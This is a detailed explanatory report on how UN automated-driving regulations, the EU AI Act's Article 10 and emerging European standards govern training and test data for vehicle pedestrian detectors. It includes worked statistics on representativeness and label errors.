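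There are two texts because countries have joined different agreements. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, which most of its members use for type-approval. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into national law, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it can't.

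Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and the 1958 agreement gives them six months to object. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reported that the new rules would come into force within a month, which was too early for this regulation. Even once it takes effect, the regulation won't automatically replace the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles.

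Both texts have the same main parts, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises for the GTR. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in three ways, present a safety case and monitor its vehicles after sale.

A pedestrian detector can be tested in simulation, on a test track or on real roads, and each method has limits. A simulator can produce thousands of scenes in which a child steps out at dusk, but the detector may react differently to real images. On a track, the camera and the light are real, but the child is a dummy. Real roads have real pedestrians, but they seldom walk in front of a moving car, so road tests capture few such cases.

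The safety case brings this evidence together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. Japan's representative made a similar point to WP.29 in March, saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

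The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under guidance wording recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply this benchmark, and authorities would not presume that any one method was better. One company might model how quickly a good driver reacts to a child at the kerb, while another might define how the car should behave and measure its performance against that definition. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but two authorities could accept different levels of proof for the same detector.

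After sale, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety problems. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, it would analyse every occurrence but would not always have to take corrective action. If the system missed a pedestrian, for example, the manufacturer would investigate and use the findings to decide whether to retrain the model.

### AI in the UN texts and their guidance

The draft GTR included a statement on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, submitted in December 2025 to clarify that statement. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the regulations and their guidance cover safety management, testing, safety cases and monitoring in some detail, but mention no separate requirement for training data.

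AI datasets did come up during the drafting. In September 2025 WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, submitted the paper that appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Even if the experts had accepted it in full, it would only have become guidance, which explains the regulations without adding obligations. The guidance was still changing in the autumn. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that a version went to GRVA, the responsible working party, for its session of 14–18 September.

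Several proposals for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarised in spring 2026, would affect the detector's data indirectly:

- The European Commission proposed that manufacturers judge test coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A footnote acknowledges that none of these is enough alone.
- It also proposed that the other road users in tests should represent a broad enough range of real behaviour and characteristics. This concerns test participants, not training images, but a company that needs varied pedestrians for its tests has a good reason to train on them too.
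- SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that manufacturers find the root cause of any collision involving the system during their own road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

The SAE proposal would come closest to a check on training data. If a test car hit a dummy because the training set had almost no people in dark clothing, the manufacturer would have to explain the cause and show what it had changed. However, this check would begin only after a collision, whereas a rule on training data would apply to every detector.

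### Driver assistance gets less scrutiny

Most perception systems on the road serve driver assistance, which the rules above do not cover. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking, and UN Regulation No. 171, on "driver control assistance systems", covers systems that steer and control speed continuously while a driver supervises. Regulation No. 171 focuses largely on keeping the driver engaged, because the driver remains responsible for noticing what the system misses. In the EU, it applies only to cars that have such a system.

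The same detector can therefore face very different scrutiny depending on the vehicle. In a driverless shuttle, the manufacturer has to analyse missed detections across the whole operational design domain and report serious occurrences afterwards. In a family car with emergency braking, the performance limits cover only the few conditions listed in Regulation No. 152. The family car has a driver who can compensate, which justifies some of the difference. But except for valet parking, the most demanding rules apply to vehicle types with at most 1,500 registrations a year, while the lighter rules apply to nearly every new car.

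### The UN catalogue of AI risks

WP.29 also has an informal working group on AI, which is preparing a reference document for manufacturers, suppliers and approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the April 2026 draft, which defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems trained with machine learning. Connectionist systems are neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals through weighted connections. The definition covers the pedestrian detector but not hand-written braking rules. It also excludes decision trees, even those trained on data, so it is narrower than the AI Act's definition.

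OICA and CLEPA instead proposed describing AI as a field of computer science that creates systems for tasks requiring human intelligence. An authority would find that hard to apply because it gives no test of which software counts as AI. With the working group's draft, an engineer can at least determine this by examining the system.

The draft lists perception among the uses of AI for driving, along with planning, motion control and "end-to-end" systems, in which a trained model turns sensor data more or less directly into driving. The accompanying catalogue sets out 23 risks in five stages of an AI system's life. For each risk it lists relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800, the AI Act, the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and other documents. GlobalAutoRegs names these examples in its summaries of the April catalogue and a draft from May:

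| Stage | Risks | What they could mean for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Improper definition of intended use | The requirements leave out wheelchair users |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | Nobody can explain a low score; a small change in the image hides a person |
| Data management | Data poisoning, distribution shift | An attacker changes labels; roads in use differ from those in the dataset |
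| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | The test set has few children at dusk |
| Use and monitoring | Concept drift, limited failure detection | New kinds of scooter appear; the car does not notice that detection is getting worse |

*Data poisoning* is deliberate tampering with training data. An attacker with access to an annotation contractor could remove the boxes around people who stand near a particular sign. The model would learn not to detect people there, and ordinary tests would probably not reveal this because so few test images show the sign. Provenance records would help an investigator find the change. Vehicle cybersecurity rules concentrate on protecting the car and its software from attack, but this one would happen at another company, perhaps years before the car was built.

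*Distribution shift* occurs, even without an attacker, when the images a detector receives in use differ from those it learned from, for example when engineers train it mostly on summer recordings from Spain and the carmaker sells the car in Finland. Approval rules cover part of this problem by requiring the manufacturer to state the operational design domain and show that the vehicle is safe within it. A domain description lists conditions such as snow, light and road type, but it may not mention the long padded coats and hoods that change a pedestrian's outline in winter. A dataset can therefore match the stated domain and still differ from what the detector encounters on the road.

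Concept drift is similar to distribution shift, but the catalogue puts it under use and monitoring because it comes from changes in the world after release. Engineers can look for distribution shift before approval by comparing their data with conditions in the places where they plan to sell the car, but they can find drift only by monitoring cars in use.

At its March meeting, the working group supported the catalogue in general but asked for amendments on *bias* and other subjects. In a pedestrian dataset, bias could mean too few images of some groups of people, or less accurate labels for them.

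The standards in the catalogue remain voluntary, but an authority can use them as a starting point for working out what good practice is.

### Fourteen risks or 23?

OICA and CLEPA submitted a shorter list in April, with 14 risks across the same five stages. A shorter list is easier for authorities with limited time to use in an approval, and some risks overlap, such as distribution shift and concept drift. But the companies that would have to answer an authority's questions also have an interest in a short list, so there should be a reason for removing each risk.

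The United Kingdom proposed an addition instead. In its view, technical safeguards depend on the organisation that applies them. It put forward six risks that affect every stage:

- insufficient governance of AI safety
- unclear roles, responsibilities and skills
- too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who check it
- safety processes that deteriorate over time
- poor control of changes to models, data and related processes
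- poor management of risks in the AI supply chain

These would be easier to add to existing approvals than the technical risks, because authorities already audit safety management. An auditor who checks how a company releases software can also ask who approves changes to the training set. The EU's supplier rule already gives a basis for asking about annotation contractors. But to judge whether a dataset has a distribution shift, an authority needs access to the data and someone who can analyse it.

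The UK's argument seems to have had some effect on the May draft, which has a new category of "whole system" risks that includes insufficient documentation and governance.

### When could binding rules follow?

The AI group's reference document will not be binding by itself. In March the group asked its secretariat to prepare a draft for WP.29's June session, and it was due to meet in London that month to discuss work beyond its first mandate. According to the April draft, existing rules may need evaluation because AI requires different testing and updating. WP.29's binding decisions in June were about automated driving and included amendments to make about 90 existing regulations compatible with self-driving vehicles.

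End-to-end systems may create pressure for AI rules. Japan has collected views from governments and industry on how to regulate these systems, including on training data and retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the common view is that Regulation No. 185 generally works for them and that they should not be treated as a special case. Respondents also considered it important to be able to explain a system's behaviour and find the root cause of a failure. Japan wants to consider possible responses next, which could include amending the regulation or only revising the guidance.

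The working group on automated driving has asked WP.29 for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed deadlines are January 2028 for intermediate drafts and January 2029 for final drafts. The group's May 2026 list of future topics includes remote assistance, safety cases and in-service monitoring, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the list does not mention AI or training data. Even if these are added, the final drafts could arrive five months after August 2028, when the AI Act is due to classify the pedestrian detector as high-risk.

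## What does the AI Act require of training and test data?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training, validation and test data carefully and to use data that suit the system's intended purpose. The article does not set a minimum number of images or a maximum share of wrong labels, and it does not list the conditions the data must cover.

Article 2(2) exempts vehicle systems from Article 10's data requirements, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes approval rules for vehicle AI. If it copied them into those rules unchanged, the maker of a pedestrian detector would have to comply with them.

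Paragraph 1 of Article 10 covers training, validation and testing datasets whenever a provider trains a model. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official consolidated text, shows that the July 2026 amendment barely changed the article. Parliament and the Council moved the old paragraph 5, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, into a new Article 4a and adjusted the cross-references.

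### How the provider must manage the data

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that are "appropriate for the intended purpose", and lists subjects that the practices must cover. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance*, a guide for engineers, points out that the article doesn't fully define data governance or data management.

The first is design choices. One such choice for the detector is the smallest pedestrian that annotators have to label. Suppose the limit is 30 pixels and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

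height in the image = focal length × real height / distance

An adult 1.8 metres tall appears 30 pixels high at a distance of 60 metres, while a child 1.2 metres tall appears that size at 40 metres. Between those distances, the rule therefore removes the child from the data but keeps the adult. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers those 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. This effect may be unintended, which is a good reason to record and examine the choice.

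The practices must also cover how the provider collected the data and where they came from. If the data are personal, the provider needs to know why they were originally collected. Street images with recognisable faces are personal data, so a provider that uses them needs to know if, for example, a company first recorded them to make maps.

The next step is preparation, which includes annotation, cleaning and enrichment. During cleaning, a program that deletes blurred frames as defective may delete many of the images from rainy nights.

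The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For example, when a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, annotators can draw the box around the visible part or the whole body. Both are reasonable, but software that estimates distance from the point where the feet touch the road needs the whole body. If annotators follow different rules, the distances will be wrong and the cause will be hard to trace.

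The provider must also assess whether enough suitable data are available, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. If the dataset has no images of snow, the company could record in winter, buy images, simulate them, or exclude snow from the system's intended purpose. Excluding snow is cheap, but this option is limited for emergency braking because UN Regulation No. 152 does not allow the system to switch itself off without good reason when conditions differ from those in the official test.

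Two further subjects, finding possible biases and correcting them, concern whether the detector works equally well for everyone.

Paragraph 2 regulates the company's procedures. A company could have a sensible procedure for finding gaps in its data and still miss one. Paragraphs 3 and 4 specify the qualities the data must have.

### Relevant and representative, but of what?

Under paragraph 3, datasets must be "relevant", "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Whether a dataset meets these requirements depends on its intended purpose. For example, a million motorway images might be excellent for detecting lanes but nearly useless for detecting children outside a school.

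The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67*. If the provider promises protection "day and night" in a brochure, a dataset with few night images is therefore harder to defend.

"Relevant" is the only criterion without a qualifier. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that engineers often judge relevance by how much the data improve predictions. Article 10 also requires the data to suit the purpose. Images from a fisheye parking camera might slightly raise a forward-facing system's detection score, but the provider should be able to explain why they belong in the training set.

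"Sufficiently representative" is harder to apply. The word "sufficiently" came from the European Parliament's negotiating text and was an attempt to narrow the duty, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which criticises the draft Act. The provision doesn't specify how closely the data must match the population, or which population that is. For the detector, it could be everyone who walks near roads in the EU, the people this car model passes, or the people who step in front of it. These groups differ, since most people a car passes are on the pavement in daylight and in no danger.

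Paragraph 3 requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties as regards the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used. For emergency braking, this phrase most naturally refers to the people in front of the car, not its driver.

### Why a million frames may not be enough

Suppose the dataset has 1,000,000 frames, of which 5% are at night, 10% are in rain and 2% show a child. If these properties are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, their shares can be multiplied:

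1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 100

| Frames | Share of dataset | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| At night | 5% | 50,000 |
| At night in rain | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| A child at night in rain | 0.01% | 100 |

The properties are unlikely to be independent in practice, so the provider has to count the frames that combine them. Young children are mostly indoors at night, and if only 0.5% of the rainy night frames show a child, the number falls to 25. In a northern winter, when it's dark by the end of the school day, the number could be higher than 100.

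Even 100 frames may contain very few children, because at ten frames a second they amount to ten seconds of video, perhaps of one child crossing one street. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, describe the same problem in skin cancer detection, where a dataset often has several images of one patient. Keeping each patient's images together gives a fairer test of how the model will handle new patients, but makes it harder to balance the datasets on properties of individual images. If the detector's engineers likewise keep all frames from a drive together to prevent leakage, all 100 frames could end up in the training set and none in the test set.

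Say the test set does get 10 of the 100 frames, each of a different child, and the detector finds every one. The largest miss rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 10, p is 26%. The detector could therefore miss about one child in four on rainy nights and still pass. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the engineers would need 299 independent frames with no misses. If one frame in 10,000 shows such a scene, a randomly collected test set would need about three million frames.

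Collecting more data from the same routes improves coverage of rare cases slowly at best. Ten times as many frames would include about 1,000 rainy night frames with a child, but these might show the same few streets and families. A dataset recorded entirely in dry weather has no such frames, whatever its size.

Matching each property separately doesn't ensure that a dataset is representative either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that engineers usually build test sets by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties the same in each set. With several properties, this requires either a very large dataset or an imperfect method, which often preserves each property's share but distorts how often the properties occur together. A dataset can have exactly 5% of its frames at night, 10% in rain and 2% with children, but no frame of a child on a rainy night, and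 a company that reports only those three percentages will make it look representative.

### Should the data copy the real world?

Aviation defines "representative" more precisely. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the approach that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects to take. Under this approach, data are representative if developers sampled them according to the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs. Statistical tests then measure how well the data fit that distribution.

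The same method would work for the detector. If the prescribed share of night frames is 5%, a sample of 10,000 frames should have about 500. Suppose it has 450. A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

(450 − 500)² / 500 + (9,550 − 9,500)² / 9,500 ≈ 5.3

This is above 3.84, the usual limit for a test with two categories, so the sample fails, assuming the frames are independent. An authority could check this easily, but only after someone has prescribed the 5%, and Article 10 prescribes no distribution.

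The obvious choice is the real-world mix. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a test set has to represent the data the model will meet in use, because otherwise its scores won't predict real performance. That is right for an overall score, but an overall score can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose the detector misses 20% of children on rainy nights and 1% of children the rest of the time. In the example above, rainy nights account for 0.5% of the frames that show a child, so the overall miss rate is:

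0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

A detector that worked equally well on rainy nights would score 1%, so the overall figure hardly shows the problem.

Engineers can avoid this by collecting far more rainy night frames than a car would normally record. They can test each condition separately, then multiply each miss rate by that condition's share of real driving and add up the results, as in the formula above. This gives them a reliable miss rate for rainy nights and a realistic overall miss rate.

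Developers can also give rare cases more weight in training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about minority groups and concludes that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. But if children appear in an unrealistically large share of the training images, an emergency braking model may mistake bins and bollards for children and make the car brake for no reason.

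Article 10 probably allows this departure from the real-world mix. It requires the data to have "appropriate" statistical properties for the system's intended purpose, and the purpose of emergency braking is to prevent collisions, including rare ones. But no provider has had to defend that reading yet, because the article doesn't apply to any high-risk system until December 2027.

### "To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete"

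Under Recital 67, labels are part of the data, so a missing box around a pedestrian is an error in the dataset. If an annotator overlooks a child in the test set and the detector finds the child, the evaluation counts that correct detection as a false positive.

A literal demand for zero errors would be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues interpret the requirement for error-free data to mean that data must be accurate enough for the context. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on using social media data in AI research, similarly reads it as a risk-based standard and applies paragraph 3 to the statistical properties of the dataset as a whole.

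This reading is sensible, but an error rate for the whole dataset can be misleading. Suppose 0.1% of the million frames, or 1,000 frames, lack a box they should have. If the omissions are random, they affect about 20 of the 20,000 frames that show a child. But annotators are most likely to overlook small figures in the dark, and only about 1,000 frames show children at night. In the worst case, all the omissions fall in those frames, and the dataset has no correctly labelled child at night. Given the system's intended purpose, a provider should therefore measure label errors separately for the conditions in which a missed pedestrian is most likely.

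The article doesn't define "possible". Three annotators per frame will find more errors than one, and five will find more still, but it doesn't specify when a company may stop checking, or whether a small supplier may stop sooner than a large carmaker.

Data engineers usually call a dataset complete when no record has missing values, such as a frame without a time or location. Wang and colleagues find that the Act broadens the term to cover representativeness and coverage of populations. A complete dataset for the detector would then include wheelchair users, people carrying umbrellas and children on scooters. No finite dataset can include every kind of pedestrian in every kind of weather, which is presumably why the qualifier "to the best extent possible" applies to completeness as well.

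Wang and colleagues also see a conflict between the demand for complete data and EU data protection law, which limits the use of personal data to what is necessary. A company that wants complete coverage has a reason to keep every image of a person in the street. Recital 67 eases the conflict, since it states that the demand for complete and error-free data should not affect privacy-preserving techniques. *PETLP* applies this to differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to protect individuals, and argues that noisy data can comply if the provider shows that the model still meets documented acceptance criteria.

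Carmakers could make the same argument for blurring faces. The blur would not count as an error, but they should still check its effect, because a detector trained on blurred faces will process unblurred ones on the road.

The end of paragraph 3 allows providers to meet the criteria with individual datasets or with a combination of them. A company can therefore combine a dataset that has many images of rain with another that has many images of children, although neither is representative alone and the combination may still lack children in rain. The wording does not clearly rule out combining training data with test data. If a provider could do that, a test set without any night images might meet the criteria because the training set had plenty, and nobody would have measured how the detector performs at night. An authority should reject that interpretation because it would defeat the purpose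 of the test data requirements.

### Where the system will be used

Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as the purpose requires. For an ordinary car this setting is very broad, because one type-approval covers sales throughout the EU. Cars drive on the left in Ireland, Malta and Cyprus, so the nearest pedestrians step out from the car's left, whereas in France they step out from its right. Pedestrians may wait for the green signal in one city and walk between slow cars in another. The functional setting also matters, because a detector trained on images from a low sports car may do worse in a van, where the camera views pedestrians from higher up.

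A driverless shuttle on a fixed route has a much smaller setting. Its developer could record the whole route in every season, and images from elsewhere might add little.

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, the official text, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its setting of use is presumed to comply with Article 10, paragraph 4. This is close to circular, since showing that the data reflect the setting is most of what paragraph 4 requires, but it does put the burden of proof on an authority that disagrees. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a reprint of the recital behind the rule, adds that this presumption is separate from the one that harmonised standards provide.

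The presumption doesn't extend to paragraph 3, so a dataset from the streets where the system will be used can still fail that paragraph if it has too few children or too many wrong labels. The presumption also applies only if the system was both trained and tested on suitable data, so a company that trains its detector in California and tests it in Germany can't rely on it.

### Synthetic images and bought data

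Article 10 does not mention synthetic data, so simulated images in a training or test set have to meet the same criteria as real ones. Article 4a does mention it, and allows providers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work.

Simulated images do well on some criteria. A simulator places the child in the scene, so it can draw the box around the child exactly, and it can produce 10,000 rainy night frames in which a child crosses the road. But if those frames reuse five digital models of children, they show only five different children. The images also depend on assumptions about how wet asphalt reflects headlights, or how a child runs, and paragraph 2 requires the provider to formulate these assumptions. The record of the data's origin should include the simulator version and its settings.

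Simulated frames are riskier in the test set than in the training set. If the simulator renders rain unrealistically, training on its images may only waste effort, as long as testing on real images reveals the problem. If the test images come from the same simulator, the detector may pass the test but fail on the road. Article 10 doesn't prohibit such a test set, but the provider would find it hard to defend as representative without having compared the simulated images with real ones.

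Buyers of data may not know where it came from. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in fields such as banking, transport, health and auditing. The interviewees often came across promising third-party datasets with incomplete documentation. Several said they would block such a dataset until they knew how the seller had collected it. One admitted that the team might experiment with it "just to see if it helps", and another called a dataset from an untrusted source a "time bomb". The sample is small, but a carmaker that lacks rainy night images could be similarly tempted if a supplier offered 50,000 of them.

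A provider remains responsible for data it buys. Under Recital 67, it may use outside firms that offer certified services to verify data governance and dataset integrity, as long as the data meet the requirements. Article 25(4), in the text that the Future of Life Institute reprints, requires written agreements with suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. An annotation contractor supplies a service, but a company that sells finished images may not fit any of these categories, so a buyer should negotiate for collection records and annotation rules before it pays.

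Recital 68 of the Act, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, also presents European "common data spaces", where companies would share data, as a way to give developers and testers fair access to high-quality datasets. Sharing could help with rare scenes, such as children on rainy nights, because ten carmakers together have recorded more of them than any one carmaker has. But a shared dataset still has to suit each company's camera and intended purpose.

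### When nobody trains a model

Under paragraph 6, the duties in paragraphs 2 to 4 apply only to the test data when a high-risk AI system is developed without training a model. This makes sense because such a system has no training data to regulate, but its provider still needs good evidence that it works. For example, a braking system built on hand-written rules should undergo the same rainy night test as a trained detector.

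The Act does not cover some rule-based systems. An AI system under the Act must infer from its input how to generate outputs, so software that simply brakes whenever radar detects an object within ten metres may not qualify.

The appliedAI Institute's guide, which predates the 2026 amendment, gives three examples of systems under paragraph 6: rule-based systems, hard-coded algorithms, and existing models that need no further training. The third is disputable. If it is correct, a company that buys a finished detector and uses it unchanged is responsible only for its test data, and possibly nobody is responsible for the images used to train the model. A regulator could argue that the finished system still uses a trained model, whoever trained it, and so falls under paragraph 1. That reading fits the article's aim better, but it would make the buyer depend on records that only the seller has.

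### Are the criteria too vague to check?

The main criticism of Article 10 is that two competent people could examine the same dataset and disagree about whether it complies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticizes the "abundance of vague binding textual requirements" in the draft Act and related law, and warns that providers may interpret them inconsistently or to suit themselves. The practitioners whom Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which checks would count as sufficient evidence. Many said that, if audited, they could produce accuracy checks and some records of the data's origin, but not a full account of the data from collection to release.

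Some of the vagueness is useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls the requirement difficult but not impossible to meet, because of qualifiers such as "sufficiently". No pedestrian detector could meet an unqualified demand for complete and error-free data. A fixed minimum number of night images would be simple to check, but it would be too low for some systems and unnecessary for others.

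The EU is relying on standards to supply the detail. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, expects these standards to specify methods for measuring representativeness, correctness and completeness, criteria for choosing between those methods, and the evidence that a provider must produce. A European working group is writing the data standard, prEN 18284. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidance covers only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on the obligations themselves will follow.

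Standards could require a provider to count combinations of conditions, keep test data independent and measure label errors by condition. They are less likely to specify how many errors are acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing about the Act's accuracy requirement, expect standards to support procedures and leave the hard value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. The Joint Research Centre also accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every system.

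In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to turn the Act into practical checks, including whether a company logs changes to its data, tracks dataset versions and examines its datasets for gaps in representation. They tested the list on a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The list helps an assessor establish that a company has looked for gaps, but it too gives no figure for how large a gap may be.

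So the provider first decides whether 100 frames of children on rainy nights are enough, and an assessor or authority may later disagree. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that a written description is not enough to judge representativeness properly, and that an auditor needs a sufficiently large random sample of the data or access to all of it. But an authority that drew 10,000 frames at random from the million would expect to find only one of a child on a rainy night.

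## Which standards turn these duties into measurable checks?

In October 2026, EN 18286 became the first European standard to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It covers how a company manages quality. Another standard, prEN 18284, should turn Article 10 into measurements of a dataset, but it was still a draft in July 2026. In the meantime, engineers can take data quality formulas from the international ISO/IEC 5259 series, but they have to choose their own pass marks.

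For carmakers, the unfinished standard, prEN 18284, matters more than EN 18286. It supports Article 10 of the Act, which the Commission must consider when it writes vehicle approval rules, so the standard could become a model for future rules on a pedestrian detector's training data. EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management, which doesn't apply to vehicle systems and which the Commission doesn't have to consider in those rules.

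### The European programme

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, in request M/593. In 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, which follows the final text of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies.

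The table below shows the development stage of the documents that matter most for a detector's data. Most entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published July 2026; in the Official Journal since October 2026 | Yes, for the duties it covers |
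| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft in July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Draft in July 2026 | No |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18115:2024 | Overview of data governance and quality | Published November 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for machine learning | Published | No |
| ISO/IEC 8183:2023 | Data life cycle | Published | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management system | Published | No |

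JTC 21 is also drafting standards on logging, transparency and bias.

### What the dataset standard would check

prEN 18284 will apply to data for any kind of AI, so engineers will have to work out for themselves what it means for pedestrians. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the document defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are almost the words of Article 10(3), with "correctness" in place of "free of errors".

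*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by the convenor of the responsible working group, lists the main clauses of the June 2025 draft. Later drafts may differ, but the order of the clauses is sensible because it follows a dataset from planning to retirement.

The governance clause includes planning before data collection. For the detector, the company would write down before the test cars leave which conditions it needs and how many pedestrians in each. Without such a plan, it could later claim that whatever it recorded was what it needed.

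Raw data and annotations have separate clauses, which is useful because they fail in different ways. An annotator can redraw a misplaced box, but relabelling can't fix an image blurred by rain on the lens. Both clauses also cover poisoning, or deliberate tampering, and refer to a separate cybersecurity standard. An attacker can delete boxes without altering the images, so a company that only checks its image files for changes won't notice.

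The draft then covers the release of a dataset. In practice, a release is a fixed version that the data team gives to the engineers who train the model, with a description of its contents and known gaps. The draft next covers maintenance, which includes retiring the dataset. A company might have to correct bounding boxes, add a label for a new kind of scooter, or withdraw images when a licence expires.

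The final clause in Davenport's outline covers the use of datasets, especially the "semantic independence" of test data. The outline doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably refers to avoiding leakage that a search for duplicate files would miss. For example, two test cars driving through a crossing one behind the other might both film the same child without recording any identical frames.

Engineers could check for overlap between training and test images by comparing the time and place of each recording. They could also use a second model to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then flag every test image whose numbers are too close to those of a training image. They would still have to judge what counts as too close.

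Some legal phrases are hard to turn into measurable checks. The working group left out the Act's rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, partly because they conditionally permit that use but don't require it. Davenport also asks how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" is nearly as hard to standardise, but the group can't leave it out because Article 10 requires it.

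### How precise does a harmonised standard have to be?

The European Commission will assess each standard against a checklist before it publishes its reference in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, a standard's text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

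These criteria are hard to meet in a single standard that covers every sector, because no one limit on labelling errors would suit every system. A workable compromise would be to fix the measurement method and require each provider to justify its limit by the harm an error could cause. An assessor could then repeat the measurement exactly and would only have to argue about the limit.

The Commission used the same checklist to review all the drafts in February 2025. It found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fit together.

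### EN 18286 and the management of quality

A quality management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have one that includes procedures for acquiring, labelling and storing data.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Its reference took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

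CEN-CENELEC's public-comment draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a driver's satisfaction with an emergency braking system that never gives a false alarm is irrelevant to the system's quality.

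The draft's clause on data management is at most a page long, but its clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and nonconformities could affect the detector's data just as much. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and corrective action means removing its cause so that it doesn't recur. If reviewers find wrong boxes around people with umbrellas, the company therefore has to redraw the boxes and find out why they were wrong. Perhaps the instructions didn't explain whether an umbrella belongs inside the box, in which case the company should rewrite them and recheck every box that annotators drew under the old version.

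*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes draft EN 18286 as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. For example, an auditor can check that a company set a limit for label errors, measured them and acted on the result. EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17, so a provider still has to show separately that its dataset meets Article 10. CEN and CENELEC therefore overstated the standard's effect on data when they published it and wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything".

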